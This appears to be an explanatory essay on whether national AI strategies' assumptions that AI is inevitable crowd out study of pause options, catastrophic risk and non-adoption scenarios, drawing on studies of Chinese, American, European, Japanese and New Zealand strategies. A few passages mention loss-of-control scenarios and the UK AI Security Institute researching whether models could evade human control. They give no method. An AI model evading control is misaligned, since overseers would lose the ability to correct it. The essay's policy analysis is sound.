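# How inevitability assumptions in national AI strategies shape which risks get studied

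## National AI strategies and the ways they can treat AI as inevitable

A national AI strategy is an official document in which a government sets goals, spending or rules for artificial intelligence. Most accounts treat Canada's 2017 strategy as the first, and China and Finland published theirs later that year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies in 205 states and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025 and 30 more had one in progress.

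Some national AI strategies treat the development or adoption of AI as settled and leave only the response to it open to choice. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) found this assumption of inevitability in strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. The worry is that the agenda then leaves out pausing AI development, analysing catastrophic risk, and choosing not to adopt AI. Testing this takes care, because "inevitable" can mean different things and a document may omit a subject for reasons unrelated to the assumption.

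### What counts as a strategy, and what a strategy can do

The number of national AI strategies depends on the definition. Faveri and Bhasin count any document that deals only with AI and covers a whole country, whether it is called a "strategy", "action plan" or "policy framework". They exclude general digital strategies and plans for one sector, such as the Canadian defence department's AI strategy. They count 49 countries at the end of 2020, while *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts Canada and "more than 30" others. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) puts the 2025 total at just over 60. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts individual policy initiatives instead, and its database, OECD.AI's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), lists more than 1,000 from 69 countries, territories and the EU. A little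 under half the world's states is a fair working figure, and the number is still rising. In *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, Whitehead (2026) reported at the end of November that Gabon's officials had reviewed a draft with development partners.

The definition of an AI strategy can also bias a survey's findings. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* defines an AI strategy as a document that communicates the objective of supporting AI development while maximising its benefits for society. A government's plan for keeping AI out would not meet that definition. Any survey that uses it will therefore find support for AI in every strategy, partly because the definition excludes plans that oppose AI.

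A ministry usually writes the national AI strategy, though arrangements vary. New Zealand's strategy comes from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which used AI for some of the "content ideation". Under Japan's 2025 AI Act, the Cabinet decides a basic plan and a central AI headquarters coordinates the measures. Outside help is common in poorer countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, attributes part of the recent spread of strategies to technical assistance and to countries borrowing each other's policies. Emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024. Similar phrases in two strategies may therefore come from a shared adviser or template, so they are weak evidence that the two governments reached the same judgement independently.

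A strategy can direct money, set up or enlarge institutions, and announce changes in the law. Canada's June 2026 strategy, "AI for All", promises a public supercomputer and aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026). Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the draft of Japan's first AI basic plan proposed doubling the staff of the body that checks AI safety and loosening rules on personal data.

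Stanford HAI treats published national AI strategies as evidence of "policy intent rather than actual progress", but their wording may still matter. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castello-Molina and Fieseler, 2026) studied 22 European strategies and found that they contrast fear with hope and call for urgency. People well beyond the strategies' supposed audience of policy professionals also use them widely as reference points in public debate about responsible AI.

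### Four claims inside one word

The most basic inevitability claim is that someone will build powerful AI, whatever any one government does. The Government of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) says that the deployment and development of frontier technologies around the world are "accelerating at an ever-faster pace". This describes a trend, which is inevitable only if no one can change it. The plan is mainly about agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own, which organisations already use. Predicting more of these systems is much safer than predicting transformative AI, which could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in most fields.

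Another claim is that a country must build AI because its rivals will. The United States called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists that plan under the heading "Driving American AI dominance". Japan's version is more defensive, saying that the country must avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". A reader can accept the forecast about rivals but dispute the accompanying value judgement that falling behind would be worse than the risks of taking part.

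Some strategies also claim that society will have to adopt AI, whoever builds it. In the foreword to MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the responsible minister, Shane Reti, writes that embracing AI is "not merely an option, it is essential". The chapter on why the country needs a strategy presents adoption as the only acceptable choice: "Either we embrace AI or risk being left behind." Yet the same document cites a 2024 survey in which 68% of small and medium-sized firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, which MBIE treats as a gap to close. Canada's government evidently does not expect adoption to happen unaided either, since it has set a 60% target and is paying to reach it. In these passages, "inevitable" means that refusing AI would be economically costly, a claim that evidence could support or undermine.

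The last claim is that powerful AI will arrive soon. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* makes a weak form of this claim when it refers to forces that are driving change "at staggering speeds". The phrase is not tied to a date or a particular capability, and the forces are social and geopolitical as well as technological.

Governments can and do accept some of these claims while rejecting others. New Zealand is the clearest case. MBIE calls adoption essential and in the same document declines to compete in building foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. It gives reasons: such models often cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and economies of scale favour bigger countries and companies. New Zealand will instead create niche applications while "building on global AI foundations", which presupposes that firms abroad keep laying them.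 So its government assumes that others will build AI and that its own businesses must use it, and rejects the idea that the country has to join the race. (MBIE adds that the focus on adoption does not rule out some local development.)

British ministers want to maximise AI's potential for growth and public services without taking a position on what comes later. Asked in December 2025 about the risks of superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks (answer republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a record of a House of Lords exchange a month later, also leaves open whether superintelligence is achievable.

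These differences matter because each claim would discourage research on a different subject, if it discourages any. If companies somewhere will build powerful AI regardless, a pause by one country would achieve little, although a coordinated pause remains an option unless no agreement could ever hold. Studying what happens without adoption looks like a waste of time if adoption is compulsory. Neither belief is a reason to neglect catastrophic risk, and someone who is sure that powerful AI is coming seems to have more reason to study how it could go wrong. If inevitability language does displace that work, the cause must be something other than logic, such as a promotional tone that leaves little room for bad news.

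### The subjects that may be missing

A pause option is a plan to halt or slow AI development, with some account of when and how the government would use it. Naming an authority with the power to stop a training run and stating what would trigger that power would qualify, but a sentence calling for "responsible innovation" would not.

Catastrophic-risk analysis is the study of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI. It covers how such harm could happen, how likely it is and what would make it less likely. National AI strategies mostly discuss smaller, nearer-term risks. Japan's second plan, for instance, covers copyright, the unauthorised use of voice recordings, effects on employment, and cyberattacks by AI agents. Such cyberattacks could become catastrophic, but a plan can discuss them at length without addressing that possibility.

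A non-adoption scenario describes what would happen if a country or sector chose not to use AI, or to use much less of it. To be useful, it has to account for gains as well as losses. The warning about being "left behind" implies such a scenario but includes only the losses and gives no figures for them.

A document can mention a risk without analyzing it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined American federal documents on AI that were active between January 2020 and January 2026. The study sorted them by 14 economic sectors and 24 types of AI risk, and recorded both what each document mentioned and how much detail it gave. Most documents that raised a risk spent no more than a few sentences on it. For nearly every type of risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it reached the study's threshold for good coverage, though a keyword search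 would have counted all of them as addressing it.

### Absent, rejected or crowded out

Absence is the easiest of these findings to establish, but researchers can still get it wrong. They have to read the whole text, including annexes, and look for the subject under other names. The sample matters too. Faveri and Bhasin could code only strategies that were publicly accessible and in English, which left 74 documents. They also drew their list of themes from the strategies, which is a sensible way to compare what governments discuss but cannot reveal a subject that no strategy mentions. To find that kind of gap, a researcher must start with a subject and check the texts for it.

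Readers can tell that a government considered and rejected an option when its strategy names the option and gives a reason for declining it. New Zealand's treatment of foundation models is a good example. The reasons may be poor, but others can contest them. Sometimes the rejection happens earlier, in drafts, minutes or replies to a consultation, and the published strategy doesn't mention it. Readers can then tell only from the working papers whether the option was rejected or nobody thought of it.

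The claim that the inevitability assumption crowds out a subject needs the most evidence because it is causal: the subject must have received less attention than it would have without the assumption. Finding the assumption and the gap in the same document does not show this, because both may have a common cause. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African strategies, describes a plausible one, a "catch-up imperative" that leads governments to see AI first as a route to development and generally to put risk second. Nigeria, for example, ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy. A finance ministry with that priority might neglect catastrophic risk even if it did not consider AI's future inevitable. Small staffs and a narrow brief could have the same effect.

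Comparisons would provide better evidence. Researchers could follow one country as its language changed and see whether its research funding moved afterwards, or compare similar countries that differ mainly in how settled they take AI to be. Testimony from the officials who drafted the strategies would also help, as would the drafts, some of which are public. A request under New Zealand's official information law led to the release of MBIE's June 2025 draft of *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The draft's subtitle was "Advancing New Zealand towards a more prosperous, AI powered future", which became "Investing with confidence" in the July version. The draft had only a placeholder for the minister's foreword, where the line about AI being "not merely an option" later appeared. That line therefore seems to have been added too late to shape the strategy's substance,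 although the draft's subtitle shows that the idea of an AI-powered future was already present. The most direct evidence of crowding out would probably be a pause option or a passage on catastrophic risk that appeared in one draft and was removed from the next, with a comment explaining why.

### When another document covers the subject

A national AI strategy may omit a subject only because another government document covers it. Faveri and Bhasin found that national security was a goal in just 15 of their 74 strategies, but they suggest that separate security strategies may cover it, citing the use of AI throughout Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy.

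The UK government covers AI risks in three separate documents. Its National Risk Register is the public version of an assessment of the most serious risks facing the country, written for people who plan for emergencies. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, answered that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI Risk Register, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The science and technology department keeps that register through a unit it set up in autumn 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The third document, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 medium-term and long-term risks and has a section on the use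 and capability of AI.

The British government also works on loss of control outside its AI strategies, so reading a strategy alone could give the false impression that the state has ignored the risk. In a March 2026 parliamentary answer, available on Parallel Parliament, minister Kanishka Narayan said that the government's AI Security Institute was studying whether models could evade human control, and that a consortium was distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Government foresight teams also cover part of the subject. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites *AI scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published in June 2026.

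Smaller countries may rely on joint assessments of AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) assesses the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems, with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. A government that relies on it might reasonably see no need to do its own assessment.

This defence has limits. A minister's answer shows that scenarios exist, but not how thorough they are. Outsiders can judge the analysis only where they can read it, and the department had undertaken, in an earlier answer, to start publishing its AI register from spring 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The defence also works better for catastrophic risk than for pausing development or declining to adopt AI. Catastrophic risk fits naturally into a risk register, which lists dangers to help people prepare for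 them. The other two are policy choices and have no obvious place in such a list. If a strategy omits them, researchers can look for them in legislation, foresight studies and the assessments that ministries make before they buy or approve a system.

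## The view that inevitability language closes off choices

Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Critics of national AI strategies think many governments write from this belief and so treat the largest question, whether to build or use AI, as already settled. In their view, officials then argue only about how fast to go, how much to spend and which safeguards to add.

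On this view, a pause option or a non-adoption scenario goes unstudied without anyone having to suppress it, because the people who control funding see no use for it. Bareis and Katzenbach make the fullest case, setting out to explain how vague talk about a loosely defined technology becomes "a seemingly inevitable technological pathway".

### Fourteen documents from four governments

Bareis and Katzenbach chose China and the United States because both claim to lead in AI, and France and Germany because they are the most powerful states in the European Union. They included any document that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially labelled and published as an AI strategy, provided it contained some policy measures, with one exception for a Biden administration document of June 2021. They ended up with five American documents and three from each of the other countries, the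 earliest from July 2017. The documents vary in type and include China's 2017 development plan, a Pentagon strategy, an executive order, a summary of a White House meeting with industry, a speech by President Macron and a French government web page.

They first read all the documents closely, without regard to country, and noted the themes. Then they grouped the themes into "building blocks" that appeared in all four countries and worked out how these fit together as a story. They focused on the structure of the documents' argument rather than the funding and regulation the documents announce. Their findings are therefore interpretations supported by quotations and don't include counts of how often a theme appears.

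The documents begin by presenting AI as inevitable, and they do this in two ways. Some present AI as a break with all earlier history. China's plan states that AI "will profoundly change human society and life", and Macron said that the revolution "is happening today". Others present AI as the latest in a proud line of inventions, as the White House official Michael Kratsios did when he recalled American oil fuelling the world's industries and American medicine conquering diseases. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that both versions portray technology as driving change and people as only reacting to it.

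The strategies also present AI as necessary because of rivalry between countries. The Chinese plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition". The Pentagon's strategy predicts that failure to adopt AI will leave "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", and the German high-tech strategy states that "the fast beat the slow". Each government ties AI to prosperity and security, and through them to social order. A politician who proposed doing without AI would then seem to be proposing to give up all three.

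The last blocks are uncertainty and leadership. The documents first describe a force that nobody can resist, then turn to hopes and fears whose outcome is open, which gives leaders a role. Macron promised "you can count on me" to build a European renaissance. The Chinese government called for stronger organisational leadership and for officials to carry out the plan "with a spirit of hammering nails".

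From this common story the four governments reach very different sociotechnical imaginaries, the term for shared, publicly performed visions of a desirable future that people expect a technology to bring. Germany's centres on manufacturing and ethical principles, and France's on a humanist mission. The Trump administration pictured free enterprise and the American worker. China's government wanted AI to help maintain "social stability", partly by detecting changes in the public's mood early. The contrast strengthens the case. These governments disagreed about what AI was for and could hardly have shared a consultant, yet all of them started from the premise that it was coming. (They were watching one another, though. The Chinese plan cites the strategies of "the world's major developed countries" as a reason for having one.)

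### From a sentence to a research agenda

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about future technology, such as those in a national strategy, can affect what people do years later. Its central claim is that these statements are more than guesses because people act on them. Bareis and Katzenbach borrow a sequence from Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who wrote in 1998 that a technology may start as an option, become a promise, and then become a requirement that engineers must meet and others must support.

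Suppose, for example, that a government writes that AI will transform the country's hospitals. This forecast commits the government to nothing, but it gives hospital managers and software firms something to plan around. A minister then repeats it as a promise with a target date, staking their reputation on it. The treasury funds the computers, patient data and training needed to keep the promise. To spend the money, the ministry sets up an office whose staff will be judged by whether hospitals adopt AI.

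The office eventually commissions research into why doctors distrust the software, how to reduce its errors and which hospitals are falling behind. Someone might suggest studying whether the same money would save more lives if spent on nurses. That question falls outside the office's remit, and the answer could embarrass the minister. The office can reject the study without anyone deciding whether the question was a good one.

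Bareis and Katzenbach support the early steps better than the later ones. Their quotations document the forecasts and promises. As evidence on budgets and institutions, they cite the research funding, rules and organisations that strategies announce, including the American task force on a national research resource that would give more researchers access to the tools for AI work. They do not examine what any of these bodies went on to study. They come closest to the final step near the end of the article, where they quote the legal scholar Julia Powles on the habit of always trying to fix AI systems, "never to use a different system or no system at all".

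Lock-in makes the sequence hard to reverse. It is the point at which earlier commitments make changing course so difficult that people carry on with something they might not choose afresh. The pressure to continue comes partly from organisations that now depend on the policy and partly from leaders' own promises, since a government that has announced a bold future looks incompetent if it fails to deliver. Supporters of a technology may welcome lock-in as proof that their policy succeeded, but anyone who later wants a pause has to overcome the spending and staff already committed to the policy as well as the original arguments for it.

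This mechanism also makes the forecast hard to test. If governments spend heavily on AI because they believe it is inevitable, its later spread cannot show that they were right, because their spending helped cause it. It doesn't show that they were wrong either, since private companies might have built the same systems without that spending.

### Research that nobody with money wants

Research on "undone science" addresses the last step in the sequence, from institution to research agenda. According to *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, a paper on civil society's role in technology assessment, Scott Frickel and collaborators introduced the term for problems that mainstream science has passed over. *Symposium*, an article on reproductive biomedicine, defines it as research that is "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" although social movements or civil society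 groups think it worth doing. The term therefore covers only part of what scientists don't know. In *Undone Science*, Hess connects the idea to movements of activists, advocates and entrepreneurs who are trying to change an industry.

Often the missing research is on a technology's risks, while there is much more industry-funded research on its safety and effectiveness. A field can therefore look busy and well funded while leaving out the questions its critics most want answered. For AI, neither a large public research budget nor a long list of projects on trustworthy AI would count against the view, because the evidence would have to concern particular questions.

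The definition requires more than an absence of research. Somebody outside the funding bodies must have asked for the research, and the funders must have left it undone or badly underfunded. The pause option meets the first condition. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, recall that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, called for an immediate six-month pause in the training of AI systems. A government that took this call seriously would have needed to know how to verify a pause and what it would cost. Research on catastrophic risk also had prominent advocates, but it fits the second condition less well, since the British government, for one, funds work on loss of control. Only the programmes and budgets of public research institutes can show whether they have neglected either subject.

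Mainstream medical and pharmaceutical research neglected rare diseases for a long time, until patient associations drew medical and political attention to them. This is an encouraging precedent because it shows that such a gap can close when the people who want the research organise. But research often goes undone because it is unprofitable or too expensive. A drug company may neglect a disease with few patients because it will bring in little money, whatever the company believes about the future. So even a clear case of undone science on pausing AI would not show that the inevitability assumption was responsible.

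### How far the four-country study reaches

Bareis and Katzenbach themselves raise one of the best objections to this view. Every government they studied claims to shape AI, but it is hard to see how leaders could do that if AI is an overwhelming force. They call the turn to leadership "somewhat inconsistent" with the determinism that comes before it.

Governments that announce rules, budgets and ethical principles for AI seem to claim control over *how* it develops while treating *whether* it develops as settled. This reading is more plausible than dismissing their talk of inevitability as mostly decoration, and it leaves the critics with a narrower case. It would explain the absence of pause options and non-adoption scenarios, which both concern whether to go ahead. But treating AI's development as settled gives no reason to neglect catastrophic risk.

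Some of the quotations are also weaker evidence of inevitability than they first appear. The Pentagon's warning about failure to adopt AI makes sense only if the United States could fail to adopt it. President Trump spoke of technologies that "could" improve nearly every aspect of life. These statements and New Zealand's warning about being left behind are claims about what would be harmful or desirable. Bareis and Katzenbach treat competition as a second source of inevitability, and the pressure may feel the same to an official. But an official who thinks refusing AI would be harmful might still commission a study of that harm, whereas one who thinks refusal is impossible would not.

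The sample is another limitation. It covers four leading AI powers, the governments most likely to describe AI as a race they must win, and speeches and summit summaries contain more grand language than budgets do. The study also doesn't compare AI with other technologies. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that their scheme might fit nanotechnology, quantum computing and bioengineering, but leave others to check. If governments write this way about every new technology, the language can't by itself explain why a subject gets less attention in AI than elsewhere. Other researchers have since counted themes across many more countries, though counting has its own problems.

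Bareis and Katzenbach make the lock-in argument cautiously. They write that strategies "might even lead to lock-in effects", and they expect resistance and unforeseen obstacles, from patent disputes to the fall of governments. They add that AI strategies are open to "radical dismissals and reorientations", as happened in the United States after the 2016 election. That is evidence against lock-in, at least at the level of policy. The narrative lasted longer than the policies, since they find that the Biden administration continued the theme of technological leadership. A critic could reasonably say that elections change policies without changing the underlying goal. However, if both continuity and reversal are taken as consistent with lock-in, the claim needs a sharper test than this.

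Bareis and Katzenbach did not measure effects on research, which is the biggest gap in their study. They examined no grant programmes and interviewed no researchers who had dropped a topic, so the study makes it plausible that inevitability language closes off research choices but does not show that this happened.

### What the drafters said they were doing

Bucher and colleagues had contact with the people who write strategies, which the four-country study lacked. One of the researchers sat on three national drafting committees over six months, and the team interviewed three policy experts. They also analysed 22 European strategies from 21 countries, dated September 2017 to February 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages.

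According to the interviewees, a strategy exists to legitimise later action, and it does so by presenting AI as both inevitable and guided by values. One adviser described the aim as "something like a political mandate for action", and another recalled a country where the president had imposed the rhetoric. These remarks are the best support so far for the idea that inevitability language serves a purpose, but the support is slight. Bucher and colleagues used the interviews to understand the context and check their interpretations, and none of the remarks they quote concerns an option that a committee considered and dropped. Some drafters had a quite different aim, to calm what one called the "hysteria" about AI in the media.

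The strategies appeal to readers' feelings in three ways. They attach values such as fairness and human dignity to AI, which makes "good AI" a moral project. They also present AI as familiar and national. The German strategy uses the slogan "AI made in Germany", and the Finnish one says AI is "already part of our daily lives". Finally, they combine hope with fear. The Belgian strategy promises that AI "can set us free", then warns that "we are at risk of falling behind".

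Bucher and colleagues checked their reading with software that scores the emotional tone of sentences. Most sentences scored neutral or positive, but a smaller share of negative ones recurred through most documents. Austria's and Iceland's strategies were noticeably more negative than many others. The scores confirm that negative and positive passages appear together, but they do not measure whether readers felt hurried.

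Pairing fear with hope affects how the European strategies use risk. They discuss harms such as mass unemployment, biased recruitment software and violations of privacy. Any of these could be a reason to slow down, but the strategies mostly use them to argue for acting quickly and building the right kind of AI. Bucher and colleagues describe a "comply or perish" tenor, in which policy looks less like an open democratic question and more like managing something already in motion. A survey that recorded only whether a strategy mentioned risks would miss how it used them.

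The twenty-two strategies are not fully independent of one another. In December 2018 the European Commission presented a coordinated plan that required every member state to have an AI strategy by mid-2019, so many officials were writing the same kind of document at about the same time. Bucher and colleagues also take seriously the idea that governments repeat each other's stories to avoid blame, because an unusual account of a new technology would give opponents and lobbyists something to attack. If so, a line about inevitability may reflect the drafter's caution more than the government's beliefs, and it would be a poor predictor of what the government later funds.

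Bucher and colleagues do not trace how stories of inevitability affect anyone's behaviour. They leave to later research whether these stories "narrow or expand political debate about alternative AI futures".

### Do warnings of catastrophe make the same mistake?

Some scholars direct the charge of determinism at the people who warn most loudly about AI. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared what one text from each of three camps assumed about the future, society and its values, science, and how much people can change. The texts came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harms to marginalised people today.

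They found all three deterministic. MIRI expects extinction unless governments halt or strictly control development, Andreessen expects prosperity if regulators don't interfere, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities gain power over it. They argue that all three present the future as fixed unless the author's own remedy is adopted, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider.

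A warning with an "unless" in it is a conditional forecast. MIRI's text calls for an international halt or strict regulation and for an "off switch", which is close to a pause option and would be pointless if nobody could stop. DAIR's researchers defend the right to refuse to build harmful systems at all. A definition of determinism that includes both is too broad to identify who is closing off choices. National strategies that treat adoption as settled make a different kind of claim, because they give no condition under which it might not happen.

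Part of the criticism still holds. MIRI presents the choice as a global halt or catastrophe, and readers who accept those terms may lose interest in anything in between, such as stricter testing or liability for developers. A government could also reject the halt as impossible and then do nothing. But Oldenburg and Papyshev used only one text for each camp, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, "whether through lobbying, media exposure, or other channels", a gap their study shares with Bareis and Katzenbach's.

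They would prefer governments to record the harms and benefits of systems already in use, try policies on a small scale and revise them based on the evidence. They anticipate the objection that some catastrophes would become visible only when it was too late to learn from them. They answer that officials can treat such scenarios as hypotheses, much as nuclear regulators model rare accidents and also tighten the rules after real ones. They concede that the comparison may not hold. If it does not, waiting for evidence is itself a choice to continue, and it rules out a pause just as inevitability language does.

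A second version of the charge is that the catastrophe literature leaves out the conditions AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and, after removing duplicates and off-topic papers, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed these conditions, and most portrayed AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest.

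This is a fair complaint about much of that literature, and it ought to trouble supporters of a pause in particular. Anyone who wants to stop a training run has to know who makes the chips and who owns the data centres. Describing AI as developing by itself hides the points at which people could intervene. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their review's sample is biased, since critical scholars may publish in places that the two databases do not cover.

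They are less convincing when they claim that catastrophe narratives are already "creating political lock-in effects". Their examples include a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction, and a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models. California's governor vetoed the bill, which makes it poor evidence that politicians can no longer change course.

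The most hostile version holds that the warnings are a deliberate distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making. He contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to the evidence against cigarettes by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives point to future dangers so that present ones seem small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it. Some of them called for a moratorium in March 2023, but none observed it. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with problems such as discrimination. Von der Leyen praised the American industry's voluntary rules moments after her remark about extinction, and according to Kayser-Bril she later pushed to weaken the Act.

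Kayser-Bril infers the executives' motive from the sequence of events, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Executives who kept training models after calling for a pause may have been insincere, or they may have wanted everyone to stop but been unwilling to stop alone. The scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed public warnings in 2023, and company profits do not explain why they did.

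Experiments can at least partly test whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people different accounts of AI risk and measured their concerns. DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation initiative, reports that they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Concern about present problems stayed high even among people who read dramatic warnings. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that talking about distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

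The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this as proof that the distraction claim is false. It is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about governments, because a person can worry about two risks at once, while money a ministry spends on one is unavailable for the other. Bareis and colleagues make roughly this point when they argue that attention to one future always takes resources from something else. But this reasoning assumes that the total budget is fixed, and a finance ministry may increase it in response to a frightening new risk.

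The main reply to the charge of determinism is that a warning can be a reason to stop. Someone who says that a bridge will collapse under the next lorry is trying to keep lorries off it. It is less certain how well such warnings work. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. Nearer harms, such as losing a job, raise more concern. A campaign for a pause may therefore do better with arguments about jobs than about extinction.

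Governments can also adopt a warning but drop its "unless" clause. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that the UK's AI Security Institute studies catastrophic risks while accepting that increasingly powerful models are inevitable. If that assumption affects the institute's work, it will lead researchers to study how to make the next model safe rather than whether anyone should train it.

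## The view that planning for AI's arrival is realistic

A government may treat AI's arrival as settled because it thinks it has no power to prevent it. A coastal town likewise prepares for storms it can't prevent, and doing so doesn't make calm weather any less possible. The comparison holds only if people will eventually build powerful AI as long as science continues, and if competition stops any one country from holding back for long. Careful versions of both claims include conditions that politicians tend to drop.

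### A conjecture with an "if" in it

Bostrom (2009), a philosopher then at Oxford, stated the first claim most precisely in *The Future of Humanity*, as the "technological completion conjecture". It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, funding affects which capabilities come first, but the neglected ones still arrive later, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route easy enough to need only a tiny effort. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines where the first piles form, but the sand fills the whole box if you keep pouring.

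The history of AI fits this picture fairly well. In a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, pointed out that important ideas about neural networks came long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. If the ideas had come late, cheap computing would have let any doctoral student stumble on them. A ban that covered only AI research would face the same difficulty, since progress in chips and other sciences would keep making it easier to break.

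But a planner can conclude less from the conjecture than it seems. It gives no dates, so it is consistent with a twenty-year pause. Bostrom also describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even while research continues elsewhere. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. Anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is therefore assuming the conclusion.

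Bostrom writes that once people have a capability, they may use it in various ways or never use it, depending on law, culture, individual choices and chance. Bostrom's conjecture therefore doesn't support New Zealand's claim that embracing AI is "essential", because a country could have access to AI for decades and use very little of it.

### Competition and the open door

Dafoe argues that competition might lead people to use a technology they would rather do without. Before he worked on AI, he wrote a thesis on technological determinism, when most scholars in the field treated the term as an insult. Critics of determinism often argued that technology only opens a door, to which Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

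Most groups can ignore a new technology until one of them uses it to gain wealth or military strength. That group then puts pressure on the others, which either adopt the technology too or gradually lose resources to those that have. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and over centuries it can look as though technology advances on its own.

Dafoe thinks this also explains why scholars disagree. Those who study particular meetings and inventions see people making choices, while those who compare whole centuries see patterns that no one chose. Wars are rare, so a researcher who studies one laboratory closely will seldom see the effects of military competition. He compares the determinist to someone who notices that the tides follow the moon before anyone can explain how.

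His main example is Japan. He says that the Tokugawa government brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and that Japan went without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, showed what their cannon could do to the shore, and promised to come back with more. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

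The example also shows that competition can leave a country room to refuse a technology for as long as two centuries, though Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that the sea protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Foreign pressure did not dictate how countries responded either. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan succeeded in modernising its state while Qing China failed. Dafoe could reply that China suffered heavily for failing, as his theory predicts. On that reading, though, the theory describes the consequences of refusing a technology and how long a country can delay them, which a non-adoption scenario for AI could try to estimate.

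Other historians give human choice a larger role. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, draws on Alex Roland's argument that people choose twice, once when they invent a technology and again when they adopt it. Dafoe doesn't deny that people choose, but he doubts that a choice lasts if it leaves a society much weaker than its neighbours. He concedes that military competition has declined in the modern era, but thinks the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics.

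Dafoe responds similarly to the complaint that calling AI inevitable deprives citizens of the power to imagine something else. He argues that people who want to change history need to know where their effort will have a lasting effect and where the system will fully counteract it. His own theory suggests that an agreement restraining rival groups could have a lasting effect, since the pressure comes from their rivalry. Dafoe says that with global coordination, humanity could deploy AI only as far as was safe.

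### A reason to start on safety early

If powerful AI is coming whatever a government does, researchers should study its dangers before it arrives. Bostrom argues that some traps may be avoidable only through foresight, and that the order in which technologies appear can change their effects. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which doesn't need an engine, so someone could have invented it before the car and drivers wouldn't have had to wait decades for it. Researchers can likewise develop a vaccine before an expected disease appears. Dafoe sees the whole field of AI safety as a bet that protections can be developed in advance in this way.

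On this argument, certainty that AI will arrive should encourage research on catastrophic risk rather than crowd it out. Dafoe, for example, expects powerful AI, and his team tests models for dangerous abilities. But one person's career is weak evidence about ministries, where a belief in AI's arrival may come with an adoption target and no safety budget.

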